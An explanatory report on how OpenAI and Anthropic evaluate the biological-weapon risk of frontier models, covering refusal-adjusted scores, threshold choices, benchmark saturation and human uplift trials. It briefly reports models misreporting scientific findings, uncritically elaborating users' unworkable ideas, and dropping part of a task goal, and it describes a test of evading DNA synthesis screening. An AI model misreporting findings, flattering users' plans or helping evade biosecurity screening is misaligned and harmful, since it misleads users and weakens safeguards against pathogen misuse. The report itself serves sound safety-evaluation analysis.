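The three figures are estimates of Astra's ability based on different assumptions about the 16 questions it declined. The raw score counts them all as wrong, and OpenAI's rule counts them all as right. SecureBio's figure assumes that Astra would have done as well on them as on the rest, which may be too generous if the model tends to refuse the hardest or most specialized questions. To reach 80%, or 48 correct answers, Astra would have needed 10 of the 16. Guessing at random among the four options would have given it about four, for a total of 70%. Astra got 86% of the other questions right, so it would probably have got the 10 it needed, though this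 is a guess.

On the other three tests the rule makes no difference to the verdict. The last column below applies SecureBio's method to OpenAI's figures.

| OpenAI's High test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | about 60% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | about 43% |
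| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | about 86% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | about 57% |

Refusals can also distort comparisons between generations. If a new model refuses more questions and the developer counts each refusal as correct, the adjusted score rises even if the model is no more capable. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. It is better to test a helpful-only model, which lets the developer measure performance on those questions instead of assuming the answers would be correct. OpenAI did this for its Critical tests.

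### OpenAI's biological rating for Astra

OpenAI treated Astra as High after it passed three of the four tests of practical laboratory skill. One pass depends on the refusal adjustment, and OpenAI suspects that two of the passed tests have become saturated or nearly so. Without those two, Astra has one pass and one failure. The High rating is still justified, because OpenAI claims only that it can't safely assume Astra wouldn't help a novice. Astra far outscores most virologists at troubleshooting, which is enough to support that claim. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a novice with Astra could make a pathogen, because none of the four tests involves a novice, and answering a question about a failed experiment is different from fixing the experiment in a laboratory.

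Astra reached none of the four thresholds on the tests for the Critical level. OpenAI needs these failures to be evidence that the model lacks Critical-level capability, and for one test it explains why they might be. The model had to predict the effects of small changes to a protein after seeing about half the data. This is easier than designing something new, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to manage the harder task.

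Most of the scores were well below their thresholds. On that protein test Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, and on a test about which animals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter, its helpful-only version scored 0.45 against 0.75. Astra was closer to the threshold on the virus-shell test, but it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So the verdict doesn't depend on exactly where OpenAI set the thresholds.

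OpenAI's choice of tests limits what the results show about Astra. All four tests concern biological design, but OpenAI lists creative ideation as another major obstacle. An expert who was already good at design, or who had specialized software for it, might want help with something else. The results are good evidence that Astra couldn't do the whole job alone, but weaker evidence that it couldn't give an expert important help. Giving such help could also make it Critical.

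### Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite test results. It compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology on a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences. The model exceeded the 75th-percentile benchmark on both parts and the 90th percentile on prediction. It also passed the benchmark on the virus-shell task. The model would have looked close to CB-2 if Anthropic had relied on the automated tests alone.

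The company decided on other grounds. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it thinks would keep the model from replacing a world-leading specialist, as CB-2 requires:

- The model recombined published ideas but rarely had new ones, and kept returning to the same design.
- It accepted whatever framing the user gave it, made plans that were too optimistic, and missed how errors add up over a long project.
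- It sometimes misreported what a scientific paper had found, in ways that only someone who knew the field would catch.
- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and wrote plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff.

Better prompts and tools reduced these problems, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

If the observations are right, the conclusion follows from the definition. A team would want a leading specialist largely for their judgement and originality, which a short, well-specified RNA task hardly tests. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also concludes from the public evidence that the model is probably below the threshold. It warns that Anthropic may have given the model too few resources on the RNA task, and estimates that the human participants had two to ten times as many. But a higher RNA score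 wouldn't have changed the verdict, since Anthropic had already set strong scores aside.

The observations themselves are less certain. According to the same review, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, with only three for chemical weapons. The experts generally used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects were somewhat worse than the finished model's. This would make the model look safer than it is, and Anthropic says the problem modestly lowers its confidence. Some of the evidence also suggests higher risk. In one exercise on crop disease, graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of generalist biologists from those of specialists when both groups used the model, although these specialists were not the rare, world-leading experts that CB-2 refers to.

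The risk level also depends on how the threshold is worded. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description is close to the definition of CB-2 that Anthropic had replaced weeks earlier, though the old definition also required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Mythos 5.1 is slightly more capable, so its verdict depends on the newer requirement that a model replace the specialist.

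Anthropic also handles uncertainty differently at its two levels. When it is unsure whether the model has reached CB-1, it treats the model as if it has. It is also uncertain about CB-2, though perhaps less so, but there it concludes that the model has not reached the level. It still gave Mythos 5.1 tighter biological safeguards than weaker models, so the practical difference is smaller than one would expect from the labels.

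### Discretion and fixed triggers

Critics object that this process leaves developers too free to reach the answer they prefer. The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* finds a bias in how companies define their highest risk levels. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build a weapon from start to finish, so a developer never has complete proof that a model has reached one of these levels. One missing or uncertain step is enough for the developer to conclude that it hasn't. Even an honest company will therefore tend towards that conclusion, and any extra safeguards it adds will be voluntary.

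In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that in established risk management, an organization sets its criteria at the planning stage and later evaluates the risk against them. They find that safety practices for frontier AI often depart from such frameworks. OpenAI introduced three of its Critical tests and their thresholds in the same card that reported Astra's scores, so outsiders can't check that it set the thresholds before it had the scores. OpenAI also doesn't state how many of the four High tests a model must pass.

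The main argument for discretion is that a fixed test trigger soon stops being useful. Besides dropping its saturated cyber tests, OpenAI has retired two of its three older tests for Critical biology. Anthropic no longer runs many of its automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on them. Yet it finds that Mythos 5.1 is far from able to replace its senior researchers. A 2025 rule that tied a risk level to those tests would now produce what Anthropic considers a false alarm for every new model. A fixed trigger could also miss a harmful ability that the old tests didn't cover.

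This is a good reason to replace tests often, but it doesn't justify choosing the decision rule after the results are in. Before running each new test on the next model, a company could publish the test's threshold and the combination of results that would change the rating. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes such triggers below the top levels, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much they have to correct the model. Companies would still need judgement to choose the triggers, and might have to revise them every year. But when a model reached one, the company would have to explain any decision not to add safeguards.

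## How is biological capability tested, and what do successive models score?

Most of the biological scores in system cards come from automated tests, which a developer can easily rerun on each new model. The simplest are sets of questions about laboratory knowledge and failed experiments. In longer tests, the model plans a complicated process using software tools. For their upper thresholds, OpenAI and Anthropic have models predict how proteins, viruses or stretches of RNA behave, or design new sequences. The leading models now score about two and a half times as high on troubleshooting as the average virologist.

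### Questions about failed experiments

Both companies use the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing at random on each statement would get a question right one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

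Because of this strict marking, the virologists' average of 22.1% understates their knowledge. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgment was independent of the others. A virologist who judged 78% of statements correctly would then score about 22%, since 0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22. Astra would need to judge about 91% correctly to score its 55.78%. On these assumptions, Astra makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the virologists.

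| Test | Format | Human baseline | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions; select all true statements | 36 virologists averaged 22.1% | The model can diagnose failed virology experiments from a description |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 80th percentile of 19 scientists: 54% | It can find serious errors in well-known procedures |
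| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions with four options | Most common expert answers: 80% | It knows things people usually learn from colleagues or at the bench |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 80th percentile of 12 scientists: 36.4% | It can find subtle errors in unpublished procedures |
| Long-form virology | Two multi-step tasks with tools | Anthropic's benchmark is 0.80 | It can plan a long process and keep the steps consistent |
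| RNA modeling and design | One dataset; predict scores and design sequences | 57 specialists | It can learn from a small amount of new data |

ProtocolQA comes from a 2024 set of biology benchmarks by FutureHouse, a research organization. Each question presents a common published procedure with a glaring error in it and describes the bad result. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options to make the test harder and more realistic. Astra scored 41.36%, or about 45 of 108 questions, but needed about 58 to reach the threshold.

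The failure is odd, because Astra probably saw many of these procedures in training, and it did much better relative to people on TroubleshootingBench, which uses less familiar material. For that test, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication, and made up three realistic mistakes for each. Astra scored well above the 80th percentile of the experts. The comparison is rough because different scientists set the two baselines, but Astra seems to do worse relative to people on obvious errors than on subtle ones. Some of the gap may also come from how graders mark short answers.

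OpenAI suspects that two tests, TroubleshootingBench and the tacit-knowledge test, are saturated or nearly so. Astra gets about half the TroubleshootingBench questions wrong, but a test can stop separating models at scores well below 100% if some of its questions are ambiguous or leave out a necessary detail. The biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific helped write the tacit-knowledge test, which covers all five stages that OpenAI distinguishes in making a biological weapon.

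Biological skills can improve separately, so a model can become much more useful to biologists without any rise in its virology score. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in the life sciences. This version scored 63.2% on a private test about real laboratory procedures, against 55.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, but it did worse than the ordinary model on virology troubleshooting, for which it had no special training.

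### Longer planning tasks

In Anthropic's two long-form virology tasks, a model with access to tools must design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. SecureBio, Deloitte and the research company Signature Science helped develop the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91. Anthropic reported 0.81 and 0.94 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 0.81 and 0.87 for Mythos 5.1 in September. All the recent models score near or above the benchmark of 0.80, so these tasks no longer show much difference between generations.

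A third test measures whether a model can evade the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. The model designs DNA fragments for ten pathogens, and an automatic grader checks whether they would pass the screening and still fit together as intended. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 succeeded for seven of the ten on at least one screening method, while Mythos 5.1 met all five of the grader's criteria for only one pathogen. Anthropic describes success differently in the two cards, so the lower number isn't clear evidence of a decline. It also raised the threshold for high concern, from evading every screening method for a single pathogen in the Opus 5 card to meeting all five criteria for all ten pathogens on every method in the Mythos 5.1 card.

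Anthropic plans to drop this test. Its grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would never produce a functioning virus, so neither a high nor a low score reliably indicates whether a real attempt would succeed.

### Scores by generation

The table below gives results on the virology test and on Anthropic's two planning tasks. "History" marks models from before June 2026. Anthropic updated its version of the virology test for the Mythos 5.1 card and retested two older models, so each of those has two scores.

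| Date | Model | Virology test | Planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (history) | Best model in the test's original paper | 43.8% | – |
| February 2026 (history) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 0.79 and 0.91 |
| April 2026 (history) | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Spring 2026 (history) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 56%; 59% updated | – |
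| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 59%; 55% updated | 0.80 and 0.87 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% updated | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% (OpenAI); 57.8% (SecureBio) | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% (SecureBio) | – |

The best score rose by almost 14 percentage points between the original paper and Mythos Preview, and by only three or four since. Small differences among the newest models mean little, since Anthropic's update alone moved the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 by three or four points. SecureBio's figures leave out refusals, unlike OpenAI's 55.78%. Opus 4.8 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview because Anthropic develops several lines of models in parallel, and the newest model is not always the strongest.

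SecureBio's results for models released since late 2023 show a long rise in scores, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. SecureBio has also written a second version of the test that makes it harder to guess answers from the wording. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both, which suggests that neither model relied heavily on clues in the wording.

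Scores on SecureBio's other knowledge tests do not improve steadily from one model to the next. On a test about human pathogens, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9%, close to the 66.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On World-Class Biology, a test of very specialized knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% and Sol scored 67.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test and worse on World-Class Biology, and SecureBio found no "distinct step change" in its biological capabilities.

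The gains are clearer on long computing tasks. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT test, an agent reads scientific papers about biological AI tools and tries to rebuild the tools. The helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, against 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. The helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra ranged from 77.9% to 106.6%, so in some cases it outperformed the original tool. GPT-6 Astra was one of the first models in SecureBio's tests to generate plausible protein designs within the time and computing limits.

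Scores have barely changed, however, on SecureBio's own, more advanced test of DNA screening. The helpful-only versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.6%, 72.8% and 69.8%. GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer to receive full marks for both its strategy and its result, but SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

### Why developers now prefer unpublished data

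A model trained on most of the scientific literature may answer a question by remembering a paper, and a model with web search may find the paper online. Neither is possible if the answer is a laboratory measurement that nobody has published. Measured answers are also useful now that models outscore most experts, because they don't depend on the opinion of the expert who wrote the question, who may be wrong.

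Anthropic introduced its RNA task in April 2026 with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. The model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an experiment whose purpose is withheld. It must predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno measures prediction by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the sequences perfectly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

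Dyno had already given the task to the 57 specialists, who were to spend no more than two or three hours on it. Anthropic gave each model eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a graphics processor. Opus 4.5 did notably worse than later models. Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to the leading experts on both parts of the task, and its average prediction beat 90% of the participants. By September, one of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts had beaten the best human prediction, though the model's average had not.

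Anthropic also tests whether models can learn from earlier work. It gives them eight graded reports by Mythos Preview and up to 24 hours of tool use to improve on them. Earlier models improved on most measures but not on their overall predictions. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This may matter more for real research than a small gain on the first attempt, since laboratory work usually involves many rounds of trial and correction.

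OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when it replaced two design tests with three based on unpublished experiments. It kept the virus-shell test, which makes four for the Critical level:

| What the model predicts | Data | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether virus shells assemble | 5,000 examples, then 1,100 to predict | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
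| How changes affect a human protein, SHP2 | 411 variants, about half with results shown | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Three viruses and receptors from 35 mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve | Daily sequencing over 30 days | 9.40 or lower | – | 12.58 |

The Astra column gives the better result from its ordinary and helpful-only versions. The only sizeable gain over Sol is 0.10 on SHP2, where the score is the share of the variation in the results that the model's predictions explain. Part of this gain could be chance, because Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 on the same test, 0.05 below the ordinary version.

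The evolution test is harder to read because lower scores are better. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which measures how little probability the model gave to the mutations that actually appeared. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over mutations, as is usual, a model at the threshold of 9.40 typically gave the right mutation a chance of about 1 in 12,000. Astra's 12.58 means about 1 in 290,000, which is about 24 times lower. Even the threshold requires only a small probability because there are so many possible mutations.

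Using unpublished data also has drawbacks. Only a few laboratories have suitable results to share, and because OpenAI chose experiments that were safe to run, the tasks differ from the dangerous work they stand for. For example, SHP2 is a human protein, and the coronavirus experiment used particles that couldn't reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges that the coronavirus experiment is less relevant to a threat than the design work it represents.

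### Tests that developers have dropped

Developers retire tests because of faults as well as saturation. In April 2026 Anthropic left out the biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Most of the other tests that Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped or may drop had faults in their questions or grading.

| Test | Status | Reason | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions (Anthropic) | Dropped by April 2026 | Expert red-teaming covered the same ground | Expert red-teaming |
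| Short computational biology tasks (Anthropic) | Dropped by April 2026 | Doubts about the instructions and grading | None named |
| Choosing the protein that binds to a target (OpenAI) | Retired September 2026 | Several limitations, including a leaked clue | Tests on unpublished data |
| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins (OpenAI) | Retired September 2026 | Another AI model's predictions served as the right answers | Tests on unpublished data |
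| DNA screening evasion (Anthropic) | Anthropic plans to drop it | The grader may pass designs that wouldn't work | None named |
| Tacit knowledge; TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | Under review | Possible saturation | None named |

In the DNA design test, OpenAI compared a model's sequences with those from Ledidi, a free design program, and used a separate scoring program to predict which would bind more strongly. Astra's sequences beat Ledidi's 11.27% of the time, and Sol's did so 13.7% of the time. OpenAI was concerned that a better score might only mean a model had learned to copy the scoring program's mistakes.

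The thresholds for the two retired tests had also changed shortly before. In June OpenAI used 50% for the protein test and an 80% win rate for the DNA test, but in September it gave its past thresholds as 30% and 90%. The changes did not affect Astra's rating, because it scored 0% on the protein test and far below both thresholds on the DNA test.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (late October 2026) still lists both of the tests under review. It calls the tacit-knowledge test "Biorisk knowledge", so readers who compare OpenAI's cards should check each test's description as well as its name.

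### What the tests leave out

The research group Epoch AI argued in a 2025 review of developers' biological evaluations that these tests measure what a model knows, not the harder parts of making a weapon. Textbook and troubleshooting questions don't measure manual skill, access to materials, or the organization needed to keep a long project going. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, also conclude that a benchmark score doesn't establish that a model can complete an experiment from beginning to end. They want developers to measure planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

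The Frontier Model Forum lists the steps toward a biological attack: ideas, design, acquisition, building, release, and amplifying the effects. The main automated tests mostly cover design and building. Anthropic's planning tasks cover acquisition, and the tacit-knowledge questions range more widely, but in both cases the model only has to write a plan or choose an answer, and its score doesn't depend on whether a supplier would deliver or a culture would grow.

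Good scores on short, narrow tests also don't guarantee that a model can finish a longer project. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. Anthropic then had the models run a 24-hour project, with a $10,000 budget, to design 30 proteins that would attach to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings. In one run it dropped part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing. Three runs are too few to rank the models.

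Written skill does sometimes carry over to physical work. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory experiments in which an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. They also cite an analysis for the view that the tacit knowledge barrier is overstated. For steps that a machine can perform, a model's user may need less manual skill than the critics assume. Studies in which people do the work with a model's help are better evidence of whether written skill carries over than any question set.

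The developers accept much of the criticism. Anthropic wrote in April that laboratory skill, practical constraints and the difficulty of obtaining materials "remain difficult to quantify", and that it was supporting longer studies of some of these factors. For its strongest models, it adds expert red-teaming and studies with human participants to the automated tests. OpenAI uses red-teaming, outside testers and earlier laboratory studies alongside its question sets.

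This reply is more convincing for the upper thresholds, where failing a test of a necessary skill is informative even if the test leaves out other things. At the lower level, models already pass most of the tests, and another high score can't show whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

OpenAI has begun to add tests closer to everyday research. In November 2026, *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI explained that older benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than what people see in the lab.

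*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes further exploratory tests from the card. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test how well the model estimates the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent computational methods, which are graded separately for accuracy and originality. In a third test, by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra tries to carry out a laboratory workflow on its own, including changing the DNA of three harmless organisms.

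These tests cover some of the missing abilities, particularly originality and judgement about which experiments are worth doing. But Bio-Probe is so small that one result makes up nearly 5% of it, and the Sequitur laboratory is a simulation, so the model never handles a real sample.

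## How much do models help people with biological work?

Uplift studies have found that models help people a great deal with biological tasks on a computer. The largest such trial in a laboratory so far found no clear benefit, although it used models from mid-2025. System cards also contain weaker evidence from human participants, such as experts' ratings of how much a model helped them.

### How an uplift study works

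In a typical study, researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in a threat scenario and randomly divide them into two groups. One group is allowed to use only the internet, while the other can also use one or more models. Both groups attempt the same task, and graders score their work, ideally without knowing who had a model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

Participants should match the risk level being tested, with novices for High or CB-1 and experts for Critical or CB-2. The comparison group also needs strict rules, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. In the largest laboratory trial, the researchers blocked these summaries along with email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. Such rules isolate the model's effect, but a real attacker could ask a person for help.

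A study of how much a model helps people needs a task that is hard but not impossible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done laboratory biology. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over about three days, each had to put a piece of DNA into bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. The paper's totals for the comparison group's second attempts don't add up. The researchers thought the task was too easy, since a model can't add much if most people succeed without it. But they had helped participants who got stuck, so the task's difficulty is hard to judge.

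Three out of five people finished with ChatGPT and one out of five without it, a threefold gain, but with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about one time in four. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Power depends on how often people succeed as well as how many take part, so even a large trial can have low power if almost everyone fails.

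### Why a ratio needs a baseline

When a model raises people's success rate fivefold, the number of additional people who succeed depends on the starting rate. A rise from 1% to 5% means four more successes per hundred people, while a rise from 18% to 90% means 72 more.

Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, close to the fivefold increase in the success rate. Going from 18% to 90% is also a fivefold increase, but it multiplies the odds by 41. To interpret a figure like "5×", a reader needs to know which ratio it is and the comparison group's success rate.

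The meaning of a score also depends on what the trial grades. Many trials grade a written plan, and a participant may double their score and still have a plan that would fail.

### Trials of written plans

Two studies from 2024 provide little evidence about current models. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 improved their accuracy on tasks about creating biological threats at most mildly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND had 15 red teams write attack plans, some with a language model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for the difference between the two groups, which means that a gap at least that large would arise 64% of the time if the models had no effect.

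Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, based on raw scores for written protocols. The two figures for Opus 4 probably come from different measures, so the 2.53 for Opus 4 shouldn't be compared with the 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 may not be real, because the samples were small and the figures have no confidence intervals. Still, 1.97 was just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance.

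The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reports a more detailed trial. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or defense, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point rubric and also checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

| Group | Participants or runs | Average critical failures out of 18 |
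|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The group using Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a group of six with only the internet, averaging 4.3 critical failures compared with 6.6. But no one produced a complete protocol, and even the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview group had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The written plans improved by a large amount, but a typical plan from either group would still fail.

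The trial is less useful for ranking generations. People using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using the older Opus 4.5, but they had three days rather than four to use their 16 hours. With ten people in each group, chance could also explain the gap. In the last two rows, adding a trained biologist to Mythos Preview made no visible difference, which suggests that the user's own skill may matter less for this kind of planning than expected.

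In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists with similar training up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. The outside graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. All ten had access to the model, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

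*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a newer trial that tested whether releasing its Beam model would add to the help already available. Ten novices used an early version of Beam and ten used a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan the reconstruction of a virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The task was so hard that the trial could hardly have distinguished the models, so the result is not evidence that they are equally helpful.

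### Novices working on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, reports the largest gains. It used eight sets of tasks to test 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

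Participants with models had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so they were right about three and a half times as often. The results for individual tests show why the baseline matters:

| Task | Without a model | With models | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
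| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| DNA fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

The virology test has the highest ratio but the smallest of the three gains. Novices with a model still scored 27.7%, above the average of about 22% for virologists without one. Only the last row shows no improvement. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, so a model could not help by finding it. They also mistakenly left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

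The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices using them scored 25.3%. The participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models averaged about 45% accuracy and those without averaged about 35%.

Participants in the study knew which group they were in, and some questions from two of the public tests were online with their answers. The researchers also couldn't rule out that someone in the comparison group used a model elsewhere, although most of the people doing written tasks worked in person for hourly pay and had little reason to cheat. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 16.7% versus 77.8%.

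### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. The research group Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and commented on its design but had no authority over it.

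The participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to simulate building a virus from a known genetic sequence. To achieve the main outcome, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble two pieces of DNA exactly, and produce a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with models did all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

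There were signs of a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with models than without reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the full set of three tasks, the estimate was 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per hundred people, given the comparison group's 6.6% success rate.

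Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend. That is fair for partial progress, where the group with models did better on nearly every measure, but not for finishing the workflow, where that group did slightly worse. The trial makes a fivefold gain from these models very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

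The other laboratory evidence is more limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled study by Anthropic with eight people that found no evidence of uplift. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a DNA cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), scientists carried out the model's suggestions and gave it the results, and the model then proposed further changes. The study is therefore relevant to experts who want a better method, but it provides little evidence about whether a novice could carry one out.

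### Why plans and computer tasks show larger gains

On a computer task, the model can often supply the final answer, and the user only has to submit it. Much of the uplift that Zhang and colleagues measured may be the model's own score, reduced by users who ignored or altered good answers. In a laboratory, the user also has to turn the answer into physical work and notice when something goes wrong.

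Scoring also contributes to the gap between laboratory and computer-based results. A grader can give an incomplete plan partial credit, but an incomplete laboratory workflow doesn't produce a virus. When Hong and colleagues counted steps instead of finished workflows, their laboratory results looked more like the computer-based ones.

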